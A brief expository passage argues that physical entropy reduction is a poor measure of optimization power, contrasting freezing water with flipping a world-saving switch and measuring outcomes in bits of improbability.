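Physical entropy is a poor measure of optimization power by itself. One critic objected that counting states would make refrigerators and oil refineries count as powerful optimizers. Freezing a kilogram of water removes about 10²⁶ bits of entropy from it, while setting the switch that saves the world removes 1 bit. If all that matters is whether the water is frozen by morning, and there was an even chance that frost would freeze it outdoors, the freezer's tail score is also 1 bit.
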